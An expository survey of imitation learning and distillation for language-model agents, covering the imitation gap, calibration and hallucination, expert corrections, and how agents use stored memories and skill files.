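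Prefix replay trains the imitator on histories from the expert's recorded runs. It replays a run up to some step and lets the imitator choose the next action, which the expert then scores token by token. The action is never carried out, so training needs no tools or live environment. The method also concentrates on early steps, where the two models' histories have had less time to diverge. Each step is 0.6 times as likely to be chosen as the one before, so in a run of 16 steps the first three get 78% of the training.

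On competition mathematics with a Python tool, an imitator trained with prefix replay had a higher average score than one trained with ordinary on-policy distillation. The gain was 2.1 points with a 4-billion-parameter expert, 2.7 with an 8-billion-parameter expert and 1.4 with a 30-billion-parameter expert. On search questions the two methods tied. Liao and colleagues argue that the gain is largest when the expert is far ahead of the imitator, but in the mathematics tests the largest expert brought the smallest gain.

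Another of their experiments better supports the underlying idea. They kept the 8-billion-parameter expert as the source of answers and varied which model wrote the histories. The imitator learned most when the expert had written them, and less when a larger or stronger model had. Stronger models presumably make fewer mistakes, so the expert's advice seems to depend on both whether a history is familiar and whether it is free of errors.

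Prefix replay does not solve the imitator's original problem. The imitator takes one action on the expert's path and never sees where that action leads, so it gets no practice at recovering from mistakes. This did no harm in tasks with at most 16 tool calls, but it could in tasks with hundreds. The other methods keep the imitator's mistakes and guard against bad advice in other ways. Lauffer and colleagues discard runs that fail the tests, and He and colleagues show the expert how the run ended before it names a better action.

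### Learning to judge actions

An imitator can learn to recover by copying recoveries, without being able to tell a good action from a bad one. Some developers have tried to teach it the difference by having a model write reflections on why the expert's action was better, then training the imitator to reproduce them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, object that this is still imitation, because the imitator copies the text of a judgment it did not make.

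Their alternative turns each recorded step into a choice between the expert's action and an action that the untrained imitator proposed in the same situation. The imitator sees both in random order, reasons about them, and picks one. The training rewards it for picking the expert's action but doesn't prescribe how it reasons. The imitator then goes through ordinary imitation, reinforcement learning, or both.

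Adding the judgment stage raised scores by an average of 5.07 points over imitation alone and 4.62 points over reinforcement learning alone. The tests covered household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. Extra training time doesn't explain the gains. On the science tasks, a second round of imitation training raised one model's score from 21.9 to only 22.0, while judgment training followed by imitation raised it to 32.9. On the shopping tasks, though, judgment training beat the second round of imitation by only 0.6 points.

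A test with false arguments comes closest to measuring evaluation. Liu and colleagues gave the model 400 new pairs of actions, each with a plausible but false argument for the worse action. The original model went along with the argument 82% of the time and chose correctly 2% of the time. Judgment training made the model much more resistant to bad advice, and it then went along 28% of the time and chose correctly 51% of the time. But the trained model chose correctly 87% of the time when it reasoned freely, so false arguments still greatly reduced its accuracy.

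The skill may also carry over to new settings. Judgment training helped in household layouts the model had not seen. It also slightly raised the model's score on hard science questions, from 51.5% to 53.4%, although the training data contained only household tasks. Imitation on the same data lowered that score to 44.6%.

These results suggest that comparison, one of the four abilities that make up evaluation, can be trained. They don't show that the model can evaluate the expert, because the reward always treats the expert's action as better and counts an equally good alternative as wrong. If the expert follows an outdated procedure, the training rewards the imitator for preferring it. To learn when the expert is wrong, the imitator would need a reward that depends on what happens after the action, such as whether the tests pass or the checkout page recovers.

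### What practice cannot supply

Every method here needs an expert or recordings of one, and DAgger needs an expert that can answer questions throughout training. In the racing game, that meant about 1,000 new steering labels per round. For language models, a stronger model can do this work cheaply, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use. Hindsight can partly make up for this. When He and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter model as its own expert, it scored 10.2 points lower on ALFWorld than it did with a much larger expert, and came within 5 points on the other two tasks.

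The imitator must also be able to make mistakes safely. The racing game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall, and the software agents worked in isolated copies of the code. An agent that practised on a company's live systems could delete the only copy of a file, and no expert could then show it how to recover the file. Even in a safe copy, practice can miss rare mistakes. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 practice runs.

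Practice can teach an imitator to recover from its own errors, but it doesn't prepare the imitator for later changes in its environment. Suppose that, in the invented version of the Amazon case, an agent had practised restarting the checkout service before the pricing service came to depend on the same temporary data. It might have learned to recover from every error possible at that time, but it would still have cleared the data after the pricing service needed it. A mentor on call during use could have warned the agent, but only if the agent had seen a reason to ask.

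## Copying an expert who knows more or can do more

On-policy training helps only if the imitator could act as the expert does. Some experts act on information that the imitator never receives, and researchers call the resulting loss in performance the imitation gap. Others have abilities that the imitator lacks. In both cases, even perfect training can produce a bad copy, and more recordings of the same expert don't help.

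### An expert who never needs to look

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, illustrate missing information with a task called Poisoned Doors. In the version with four doors, the first has 1 point behind it and a combination lock. The code never changes, but the agent isn't told what it is. The other three doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each round, has 2 points behind it, and the agent loses 2 points if it opens either of the others. An agent that doesn't know where the 2 points are does best by working out the code through trial and error and then collecting 1 point per round. The expert knows where the 2 points are and opens that door immediately.

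In the recordings, the expert opens each unlocked door about a third of the time and never touches the lock. The imitator can't see why the expert picked a particular door, so it learns to open one of the three unlocked doors at random. Its expected score is (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67 per round. With N doors, the score is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which approaches −2 as N grows. An agent that only typed in wrong codes would do better than the imitator, with a score of 0.

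DAgger doesn't help, because when the imitator asks the expert which door to open, the answer gives it no way to identify the right door in the next round. Training on reward afterwards is not much better. Weihs and colleagues point out that the imitator must first unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) adapts an older puzzle in which the agent can find out what it doesn't know. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold, and each arrangement is equally likely. The agent gains 10 points if it opens the door with the gold and loses 100 if it opens the door with the tiger. It can listen at the doors first for a 1-point penalty, and in the simplest version listening always reveals where the tiger is.

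The expert already knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. An imitator therefore never learns to listen, and it opens a door at random. Before discounting (counting later rewards for less), its expected return is (10 − 100)/2 = −45. An agent that listens first gets 10 − 1 = 9. Listening would still help if the sound pointed to the right door only 80% of the time, because an agent that listened once and trusted the result would expect −13.

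Vuorio and colleagues give a more practical example, a fruit-picking robot without a sense of touch. The robot should turn a fruit around and look at it from all sides when its ripeness is unclear, but human pickers never demonstrate this because they can feel whether fruit is ripe.

### Averaging over what the imitator cannot see

Weihs and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in any task, as long as the imitator is flexible enough. Let o be what the imitator observes and h the information that only the expert has. The expert takes action a with probability E(a | o, h). The imitator must use a single set of probabilities, q(a | o), for every h, because it can't tell one h from another. Under the log loss used in behavior cloning, its average penalty when it observes o is

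−Σₕ P(h | o) Σₐ E(a | o, h) ln q(a | o).

The logarithm doesn't depend on h, so we can first average the expert's probabilities over h to get Ē(a | o) = Σₕ P(h | o) E(a | o, h). The penalty becomes −Σₐ Ē(a | o) ln q(a | o), which is smallest when q equals Ē. The best possible imitator therefore takes each action with the expert's probability, averaged over everything the imitator can't see.

The average is harmless if the expert would take the same action whatever h is. A driver who knows the name of every street steers around a bend the same way as one who doesn't. The average is dangerous when each of the expert's actions is right for one value of h and wrong for the others, as with the doors.

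*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) applies this result to language models and calculates how much of the gap no training can close. This amount is the mutual information between h and the expert's action, which measures how much knowing h would help an observer predict the action. It is ln 2 (about 0.69) for the tiger and ln 3 (about 1.10) for the four doors. The recorded choices alone don't reveal this gap, because an expert who tossed a coin would produce the same pattern of choices. The real expert always finds the gold, which a coin-tosser would not, but behavior cloning ignores outcomes.

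Averaging can also waste time without causing a disaster. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a row of cells with a goal at one end, and only the expert knows which end. If there are ten cells on each side and the agent can see one cell ahead, a sensible agent walks to one end and turns back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 moves on average. The imitator steps left or right with equal probability until it sees an end, and needs about 91 moves. In experiments with a two-dimensional version, imitators did nearly as well as possible when they could see as far as the expert, but much worse when the expert could see even slightly farther.

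Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, found something very like the tiger puzzle in models that answer questions about images. In the training methods they studied, the expert sees an enlarged crop of the part of the image that matters, while the imitator sees the whole image. The important part typically takes up 68% of the expert's visual input and 1.1% of the imitator's. The imitator has a zoom tool, which it used on every question before training. In Dai and colleagues' tests, four imitators that other groups had trained this way zoomed on only 7% to 59% of questions, and they agreed with false claims about the image 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model.

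An expert that already has the cropped image never zooms, so the imitator learns to answer with confidence but not to zoom. A developer who watched only the overall scores might have been satisfied, because one of the four methods averaged 76.8% on six tests of fine visual detail, compared with 71.7% for a model trained on the same data with reward alone.

### Writing as if one knew

In basic language-model training, the experts are the people who wrote the text. Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, argued that copying these experts teaches a model to assert things it doesn't know. Someone who knows a friend's birthday writes it down without asking anybody. A model that copies people asks as rarely as they do, so when it doesn't know the birthday, it guesses a date.

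The averaging formula shows how the model picks a date. Sampling an action from Ē(a | o) is equivalent to drawing a value of h at random from P(h | o) and then acting as the expert would after seeing that h. The model's output therefore contains a guess at the missing fact, written as confidently as if someone had looked it up.

If the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, it has represented its ignorance correctly, but each sentence it produces still names one date in the tone of someone who knows it. Gao stressed that this failure is silent. In theory, developers could put everything the writer knew into the model's input, but people rely on so much unstated knowledge that something will always be missing.

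A model that copies a writer who knows less than it does will ask questions it doesn't need to ask, which is wasteful but less dangerous than copying one who knows more. The same problem arises with differences in skill. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it copies will use a calculator as rarely as they do, which is too rarely for its own ability.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a similar conclusion from statistics. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their theory compares writing with the easier task of telling valid statements from plausible errors. Any language model can do this task, if imperfectly, by accepting statements it gives a probability above some threshold. They prove that a model's rate of false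 output is at least about twice its error rate on this task, minus two corrections that are usually small. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

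Gao and Kalai and colleagues agree that a model can copy true statements and still produce false ones. They differ more about how to fix this. Gao expected training on reward to push a model toward calibration, meaning confidence that matches its accuracy, because an overconfident agent gets less reward. Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that this depends on the scoring. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of success is worth making. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure. Gao did warn that good rewards are hard to design, and the way most benchmarks are scored supports this.

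An informed expert's confidence can harm a model that copies it, even when everything the expert writes is correct. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a model write two sets of 800 correct mathematics solutions, one unaided and the other with a correct solution in view. They then trained a copy of the model on each set and tested both copies on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The original model scored 54.8%, the copy trained on the unaided solutions scored 51.0%, and the copy trained on the other set scored 20.2%.

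The solutions written with the answer in view averaged about 2,000 tokens instead of 12,000. In a smaller comparison, they also contained about 9 words of doubt each, such as "wait" or "maybe", compared with about 180 in unaided solutions. An unaided solver needs to notice when an approach is failing, which is unnecessary for a writer who has already seen the answer. Because the solutions also differed in length, it is hard to be sure that the missing doubt did the damage. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) strengthens that explanation, because its model never saw the answers. The model wrote correct solutions after being told not to express doubt, and training on them cut a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the same competition from 80.0% to 43.3%.

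Stated confidence rises too. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to copy a version of itself that could see a worked example or the solution. On science questions, one form of this training raised the model's average stated confidence from 90% to 97%, while its accuracy was only 49%. But overconfidence, which they measure as average confidence minus accuracy, shrank in all eight of their comparisons because accuracy rose by more than confidence did. Their figures therefore don't support their conclusion that such training worsens overconfidence.

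Some of their results are still worrying. On tool-use tasks, training cut the chance that a right answer got strictly higher confidence than a wrong one from 40% to 9%. To fix this, they let the imitator copy the expert's reasoning but not its confidence. They run the imitator several times on each question, measure how often it succeeds, and train it to state that success rate as its confidence. On the tool-use tasks, this reduced overconfidence from 32 percentage points to slightly below zero, with no loss of accuracy.

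### When the imitator is slower or clumsier

Paul Christiano's essay *Against mimicry* considers an AI system that predicts what its user would do and does that. The approach is attractive for safety because a perfect copy never does anything the user wouldn't do. Christiano objects that machines and people have different abilities, so in any rich setting the copy won't be perfect, and the closest imperfect copy may be useless.

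In his example, a robot learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks over the pile the other 5% of the time. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock them over just as the person does.

A common measure of the difference between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the robot's probability of the outcome times the logarithm of the ratio of the robot's probability to the person's. A robot that always fails has a divergence of 1 × ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. A robot that always stacks slowly does something the person never does, so its divergence is ln(1/0), which is infinite. The divergence would be infinite even if the robot stacked slowly only once in a thousand tries. By this measure, a robot that always fails is the best copy of a person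 who nearly always succeeds.

On-policy distillation often uses the divergence in this direction. Behavior cloning uses the other direction, with the person's probabilities and the robot's swapped. Every policy open to the robot then scores infinity, because the person makes fast stacks and the robot can't. If the robot could manage a fast stack at most once in a thousand tries, the measure would become finite. But slow stacking would still earn no credit, so the measure would be lowest when the robot made that one fast stack and knocked the blocks over the other 999 times.

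A defender of imitation can reply that a good predictor, given enough data, will learn to do everything a person does that it is capable of learning, so failures like the robot's come from too little data or a poor approximation. This is a reasonable hope for language models, which can produce any text a person can type and often become more capable with more training. But the argument doesn't help with a robot whose arm is slow, and it helps only partly with a small model copying a large one.

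The other reply, which is harder to answer, is that wanting the robot to just get the blocks stacked amounts to wishing for a safe system that pursues goals. If we had one, nobody would bother with imitation. To prefer the slow stack, the robot needs some standard other than resemblance to the person, and once it has one, the rule of doing only what the person would do no longer protects it. Christiano thinks that falling back on maximizing a score is sensible, though it brings other problems.

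The best plan also depends on the learner's ability. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) describe a driver who can reach a goal by two roads. The short road is narrow, with a cliff on either side, and the long one is safe. The expert takes the short road quickly and without trouble. A learner that can't stay on the narrow road should take the long one, even though the expert never does.

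Ross and Bagnell's example illustrates a limitation of their own method, AggreVaTe, which they designed to make learners account for the consequences of their actions. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, so a learner could learn to drive off a cliff, because the expert is easy to copy after that. AggreVaTe lets the learner drive for a while, has it try some action, and then hands control to the expert, who finishes the trip. The learner trains on the total penalty that follows each action, so it learns to avoid actions from which even the expert can't recover.

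The method calculates this cost as if the expert will drive the rest of the trip, but the learner will be driving alone. Suppose the short road costs the expert 10 and the long road costs 20, while the learner has a 30% chance of a fall on the short road that costs 1,000. The method compares 10 with 20 and picks the short road, even though the learner's expected cost is about 310 on that road and 20 on the long one. An older method, SEARN, avoids this mistake by letting the learner finish the trip, but Ross and Bagnell note that this can be impractical and that people who use SEARN usually substitute the expert's cost anyway.

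### What weaker models gain from stronger ones

The experiments in Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, give a good picture of how far imitation can take a weaker language model. The models are old by now, but the comparison covers three kinds of task. Llama 3 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters first copied recorded demonstrations. They then went through a correction method called LEAP, with GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time, as the expert. (Dai and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated method.)

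| Task and imitator | After copying demonstrations | After LEAP | GPT-4o on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household text game, 8 billion | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| Simulated web shop, 8 billion (score) | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| Shell commands, 8 billion | 41.4% | 49.9% | 71.3% |
| Shell commands, 70 billion | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |

Plain copying greatly improved the small model in the household game, where it had solved 0.7% of tasks before training. On the other tasks, the models trained this way remained well behind GPT-4o. With corrections, the small model surpassed GPT-4o in the game and the shop, but it stayed more than 20 points behind on shell commands, where the larger model matched GPT-4o. The small model may have lacked the ability this task requires.

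In the household game, most of the benefit came from the extra information the expert received, more than from GPT-4o's strength. When Choudhury and Sodhi used the 8-billion-parameter model as its own expert, it also reached 91.8%, though it took two rounds of training.

That information included where the objects were and which actions would solve the task. By the averaging argument it should have done harm, but LEAP tells the expert to use the information without giving it away. After the imitator plays, the expert looks at its failed games, picks out the bad moves, and writes a better action and a reason for each. Suppose the task is to find a phone, the phone is on a desk, and the imitator is searching every drawer. The expert writes that phones are often on desks, so it is quicker to search desks first, but doesn't say which desk this phone is on. The imitator can follow this advice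 in a new house without knowing where the phone is.

Choudhury and Sodhi tested how much the expert should reveal by giving it five different sets of instructions. After one round of training, the imitator solved 73.1% of tasks when it learned from the expert that revealed the least, and 91% when it learned from the middle one. The expert that used its information most freely gave advice that the imitator could never have worked out. The imitator that learned from it solved only 5.2% of tasks, far below the 65.7% solved before any corrections.

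According to LEAP's theory, at least one of the imitators it produces has an average reward per step at most H × (ε + γ) below the expert's. H measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake, ε is the distance between the informed expert's actions and the best policy available to the imitator, and γ is an error that shrinks with more rounds of training. Giving the expert more information raises its own reward but also tends to raise ε. LEAP balances these effects only through instructions in the expert's prompt, so nothing guarantees that the expert won't reveal information the imitator lacks.

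When the expert is a program, developers can limit the information it uses instead of relying on it to ignore what the imitator can't see. *RAIL* (2026) trains the expert to act only on information that the imitator can also recover from its own observations, and *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach. Such an expert performs worse than one that sees everything, but the imitator can reproduce what it does. In the tiger puzzle, this expert would have to listen, and the recordings would include that step.

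Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, found the same advantage in a scheduling problem where patients arrive unpredictably and a program must assign each one to a doctor. Imitators learned better policies from experts that planned for several possible futures than from experts that knew exactly who would arrive. Practice with corrections helped mainly when the expert had full information. The other imitators did well from recordings of their experts' decisions alone.

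Too much information can make an expert a worse guide. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) compares language-model experts that see a whole solution with experts that see part of it. Seeing the whole solution helped most when solutions were a few hundred tokens long, but on long problems it was a disadvantage of as much as 9.1%.

### Knowing when to stop copying

Developers often can't limit what the expert knows, because the expert is a person or an existing program. ADVISOR, a method from Weihs and colleagues, instead changes when the imitator copies the expert. It combines imitation with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error on reward, and adjusts the balance between the two for each situation.

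To do this, ADVISOR trains an auxiliary policy by imitation alone, using only what the imitator can observe. If the auxiliary policy can reproduce the expert's action, the imitator isn't missing anything important and should copy the expert. Otherwise, it should learn from reward. The weight on imitation is e^(−αd), where d is the divergence between the expert's action and the auxiliary policy's, and developers choose α. At the tiger's doors, the auxiliary policy can only guess, so d is ln 2. With α set to 4, imitation gets a weight of about 0.06 and reward gets the rest.

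In Poisoned Doors, pure imitation scored −0.59, close to the value the theory predicts. Reward alone scored 0, since the agent never found the code, and the usual combinations of the two scored −0.17. ADVISOR scored 1, the most an agent without inside knowledge can reliably get. ADVISOR also did well with a faulty expert. When Weihs and colleagues made the expert give random advice near the goal in a lava-crossing task, imitation scored 0.02 out of 1 and ADVISOR scored 0.94.

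The advantage is smaller in more realistic tasks. In a simulated home, ADVISOR reached a given point in 88.2% of trials, against 79.0% for reward alone and 76.7% for imitation alone. In a search for objects, it learned faster than reward alone but finished slightly behind, with 29.9% against 31.6%. The method should in principle also help when the robot lacks an ability the expert has. If a robot can't stack blocks quickly, its actions will also differ from the expert's, and the reward would then favor stacking slowly. But the method needs a reward designed by someone and an expert that can answer throughout training.

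Hossain and colleagues use a simpler switch for language models. Their expert is a copy of the imitator that can see the solution. When a small expert of this kind took over attempts that were heading for a wrong answer, it finished correctly 77% of the time, against 37% for the imitator. On attempts that were going well, the figures were 99% and 95%, so the hidden solution hardly mattered. They therefore train only on attempts that reach the right answer. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this improved scores on competition mathematics by about 3 points, while training on all attempts improved them by 0.14. However, the model learns nothing from problems it never solves.

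When the imitator can obtain the missing information itself, developers can train it to do so directly. Dai and colleagues train their image model separately on each decision. The model gets a reward for zooming in on the region that the expert saw, learns when to zoom from its own failures without the zoom tool, and copies the expert only in how to answer. Their smaller model still used the tool on 87% of questions after this training. It averaged 5.5 points more on the six image tests than a model that had only copied the expert's answers.

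Vuorio and colleagues depart furthest from copying. Their method, BIG, uses the recordings to infer what the expert was trying to achieve, expressed as a range of reward functions that would explain its choices. The expert never listened, so the recordings don't show how large the penalty for listening is, and a person supplies an estimate of the penalty for such unseen actions. BIG then uses a simulator to find the policy with the best expected result for an agent that knows less than the expert, given everything the agent is unsure of.

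With the rewards in the tiger puzzle, listening beats guessing as long as it loses the agent fewer than 55 points, so the estimate could be badly wrong and the agent would still learn to listen. In experiments, BIG explored when the expert had extra information and behaved like the expert when it didn't. But the method relies on a simulator that varies the hidden facts realistically, and on a person who has thought that the agent might need to listen.

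## Following plans retrieved from memory and skill files

Unlike an imitator, an agent that looks up a plan during a task can reread it and compare it with the task before acting. Whether it makes that comparison depends a good deal on how it got the plan.

### From the task to the action

Agents retrieve plans mainly from memories and skill files. A memory holds records of the agent's own earlier tasks. A skill file is a set of instructions, usually written by someone else and sometimes packaged with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out a particular kind of task.

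Retrieval from memory typically works like this:

1. A task arrives.
2. The system turns the task's description into a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares this list with those of earlier tasks.
3. It copies the most similar records into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it responds. Each record shows an old task and what the agent did.
4. The model decides what to do, using the old cases as examples.
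5. When the task is over, the system may add it to the memory.

The agent first sees only the name and a short description of each skill file. If it decides a file is relevant, it loads the main instructions and can then open any scripts or reference documents that come with them.

Only step 2 of the memory procedure tests whether a plan fits, and it measures only how similar two descriptions are. Two requests to restart the checkout service may match word for word even if the pricing service started to depend on the temporary data between the first request and the second. With a skill file, the model judges the fit itself, but only from a sentence or two about what the file is for. After that, no step requires the model to look for a conflict between the plan and the task, although it can still notice one because it has both in view.

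### Memories that spread mistakes

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this procedure in three agents. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one planned a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each started with 100 to 180 records and worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks.

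Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. They call this experience-following. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, but the pattern also appeared with two larger models.

Following a past run helps only if its output was right, so it matters which runs the agent stores. The table shows how often each agent succeeded under four storage rules.

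| What the agent stored | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the first records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that agreed with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the three agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they added nothing to memory. Stored mistakes are the obvious explanation, but a memory of 2,000 records also differs from one of 180 in other ways. To isolate the effect of mistakes, Xiong and colleagues set up a second version of the driving agent for each storage rule. It retrieved the same cases for every task but showed the correct path instead of the stored one, so any difference between the two versions must come from errors in the stored paths.

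From the start, the agent did worse with its own paths than the error-free version did. When it stored every run, or every run that a language model approved, the gap widened over successive tasks, as we would expect if the agent copies an error, stores the copy, and retrieves it for a later task. When it stored only runs that agreed with the correct answer, the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent overtook the error-free version. This last result surprised the researchers. Perhaps an agent can follow its own successful work more easily than someone else's.

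Errors can also do harm without accumulating. In another test, the researchers added noise to the driving agent's first records and prevented it from storing new ones. Its performance still dropped sharply within 500 tasks.

This is compounding error on a larger scale, because a mistake in memory can also spoil later tasks, even though each one starts afresh.

Some records contain no mistakes but are still poor examples, because they look like the current task but don't help with it. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting any record that the agent had used several times with poor results on average. When the judge of those results had the correct answers, deletion raised success on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%, and on patient records from 38.9% to 42.7%. When the judge was a language model without the answers, success on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. An agent at work doesn't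 have the correct answers either, so its results would probably be closer to the second case.

### Rules that seem to confirm themselves

Many agents also store lessons from their runs. A rule such as "clear the temporary data before restarting checkout" is shorter than a full record and easier to apply. But to write it, the agent has to decide which details of the run mattered.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent might relearn a wrong rule after someone deletes it. Suppose an agent clears the data, restarts checkout, and sees the service recover, though restarting alone would have worked. It writes a rule to do both and follows it from then on. Checkout recovers every time, so the memory fills with successes that all include the unnecessary step. The agent can't learn from these records that the rule is wrong, because it has stopped trying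 a restart alone. If someone deletes the rule, the agent can derive it again from the same records, a cycle Wang and colleagues call error reproduction.

Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the raw runs and their outcomes but not the rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar runs and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance from them. This guidance can be a pattern of actions or a broader plan drawn from successful runs, or a warning drawn from failed ones. The system chooses among these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks, and discards the guidance afterwards. A bad rule can therefore directly guide only one task. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the cycle can continue in a weaker form, because the actions taken under the rule stay in the records.

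They tested several designs with three models on simulated science experiments, online shopping, and household tasks in a text game. The table gives average success on new tasks after ten rounds of practice.

| What the agent kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules | 49.0% |
| Runs and rules | 49.3% |
| Runs | 53.5% |
| Runs, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

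Stored rules were better than no memory on average, but worse than the runs they came from. The clearest evidence against keeping rules is a comparison where the agent wrote guidance the same way and either saved or discarded it. Llama-4-Scout's success rate in the household game was 54.7% when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it saved it, slightly below its 29.3% with no memory. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a more capable model, which succeeded 96.0% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 92.7% when it saved it.

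It is less certain that error reproduction caused this damage. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules that descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 points. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, since they lower the success rate of every rule used in them, so the researchers treat the result as an association. When they gave an agent deliberately wrong rules on 30 tasks, it succeeded on 20%, compared with 23% without rules and 40% with correct ones, so the difference between wrong rules and none was about one task.

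Checking the rules before saving them helped in one test but not in another. When GPT-5.5 screened each new rule in the web shop, an agent that relied on stored rules improved from 38.7% to 46.0%. Adding screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. A rule can pass review and still be worse than guidance written for the task at hand.

Remembering every run hurt the agents of Xiong and colleagues but helped those of Wang and colleagues. This is probably because Anti-Persistence records whether each run succeeded, so its agents can use failures as warnings. In the earlier study, agents retrieved failures as examples to follow. Keeping raw experience seems fairly safe when the agent knows how each run ended. Games and test suites provide this information automatically, but many real tasks don't.

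### Files that people chose

A skill file gives an agent knowledge that its own runs may never supply. Li, Liu and colleagues (*SkillsBench*, 2026) counted about two million public skill files, compared with 37,000 in their January 2026 count.

*SkillsBench* measures how much good skill files help agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, each graded pass or fail by an automatic test. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Each combination attempted every task three times without skill files and three times with curated files, which people had selected for the task. The agent could see that the curated files were available but had to decide whether to open them.

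All 18 configurations did better with the skill files, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, and the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Pass rates rose most in natural science, by 28.8 points, compared with 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training data containing much less about specialised scientific procedures than about programming. In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a file, they improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. With a file that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the functions that compute it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

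Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, object that such files come close to giving the agent the answer. They describe a flood task whose three files supplied the data service to call, the web address for the flood thresholds, and code for counting flood days. Li and colleagues, however, forbade solutions to particular tasks and screened the files for leaked names and outputs. Both sides may be right, because a procedure can be general enough for every flood study and still leave the agent little to work out in this one.

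Two design choices also favor the files. The tested files come from the top quarter for quality and average 10.1 out of 12, while public files average 6.2. The reviewers also rejected tasks on which files made no measurable difference. The gain of 16.6 points is therefore an estimate of how much good files help on tasks where files make a difference, and is weak evidence about the typical file on the typical task.

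Even here, files lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, though by no more than 7.4 points. Some files prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would do, some replaced a method the agent was already better at, and some relied on software that the agent couldn't debug. Tasks with the longest instructions gained only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for those with the shortest, but only five tasks were in the longest group.

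### Files that agents write for themselves

An agent that could write its own skill files wouldn't need to borrow them. Li and colleagues tested whether agents could do this, using three of the configurations. In one session, an agent studied the task and wrote instructions without solving it. A new session then attempted the task with only those instructions.

| Configuration | No file | Own file | Curated file |
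|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with their own files than with none. Li and colleagues looked for the reasons in a small set of runs, chosen because the gaps were extreme. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they checked, the agent never opened the file. This explains why the file didn't help but not why the results got worse, since an unopened file should leave the result unchanged. With Claude Code, writing the file could use up the time for the task.

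In one case, the agent did use its own file, in a task to work out an object's mass from a three-dimensional scan. The file stated confidently that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. In both runs, the agent used the script without question and gave a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude, though every other step was correct. The curated file for the same task included a warning against assuming millimetres. Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the task was evidently ambiguous. That ambiguity makes the agent's failure to question its own file more worrying, because the file presented a guess as fact.

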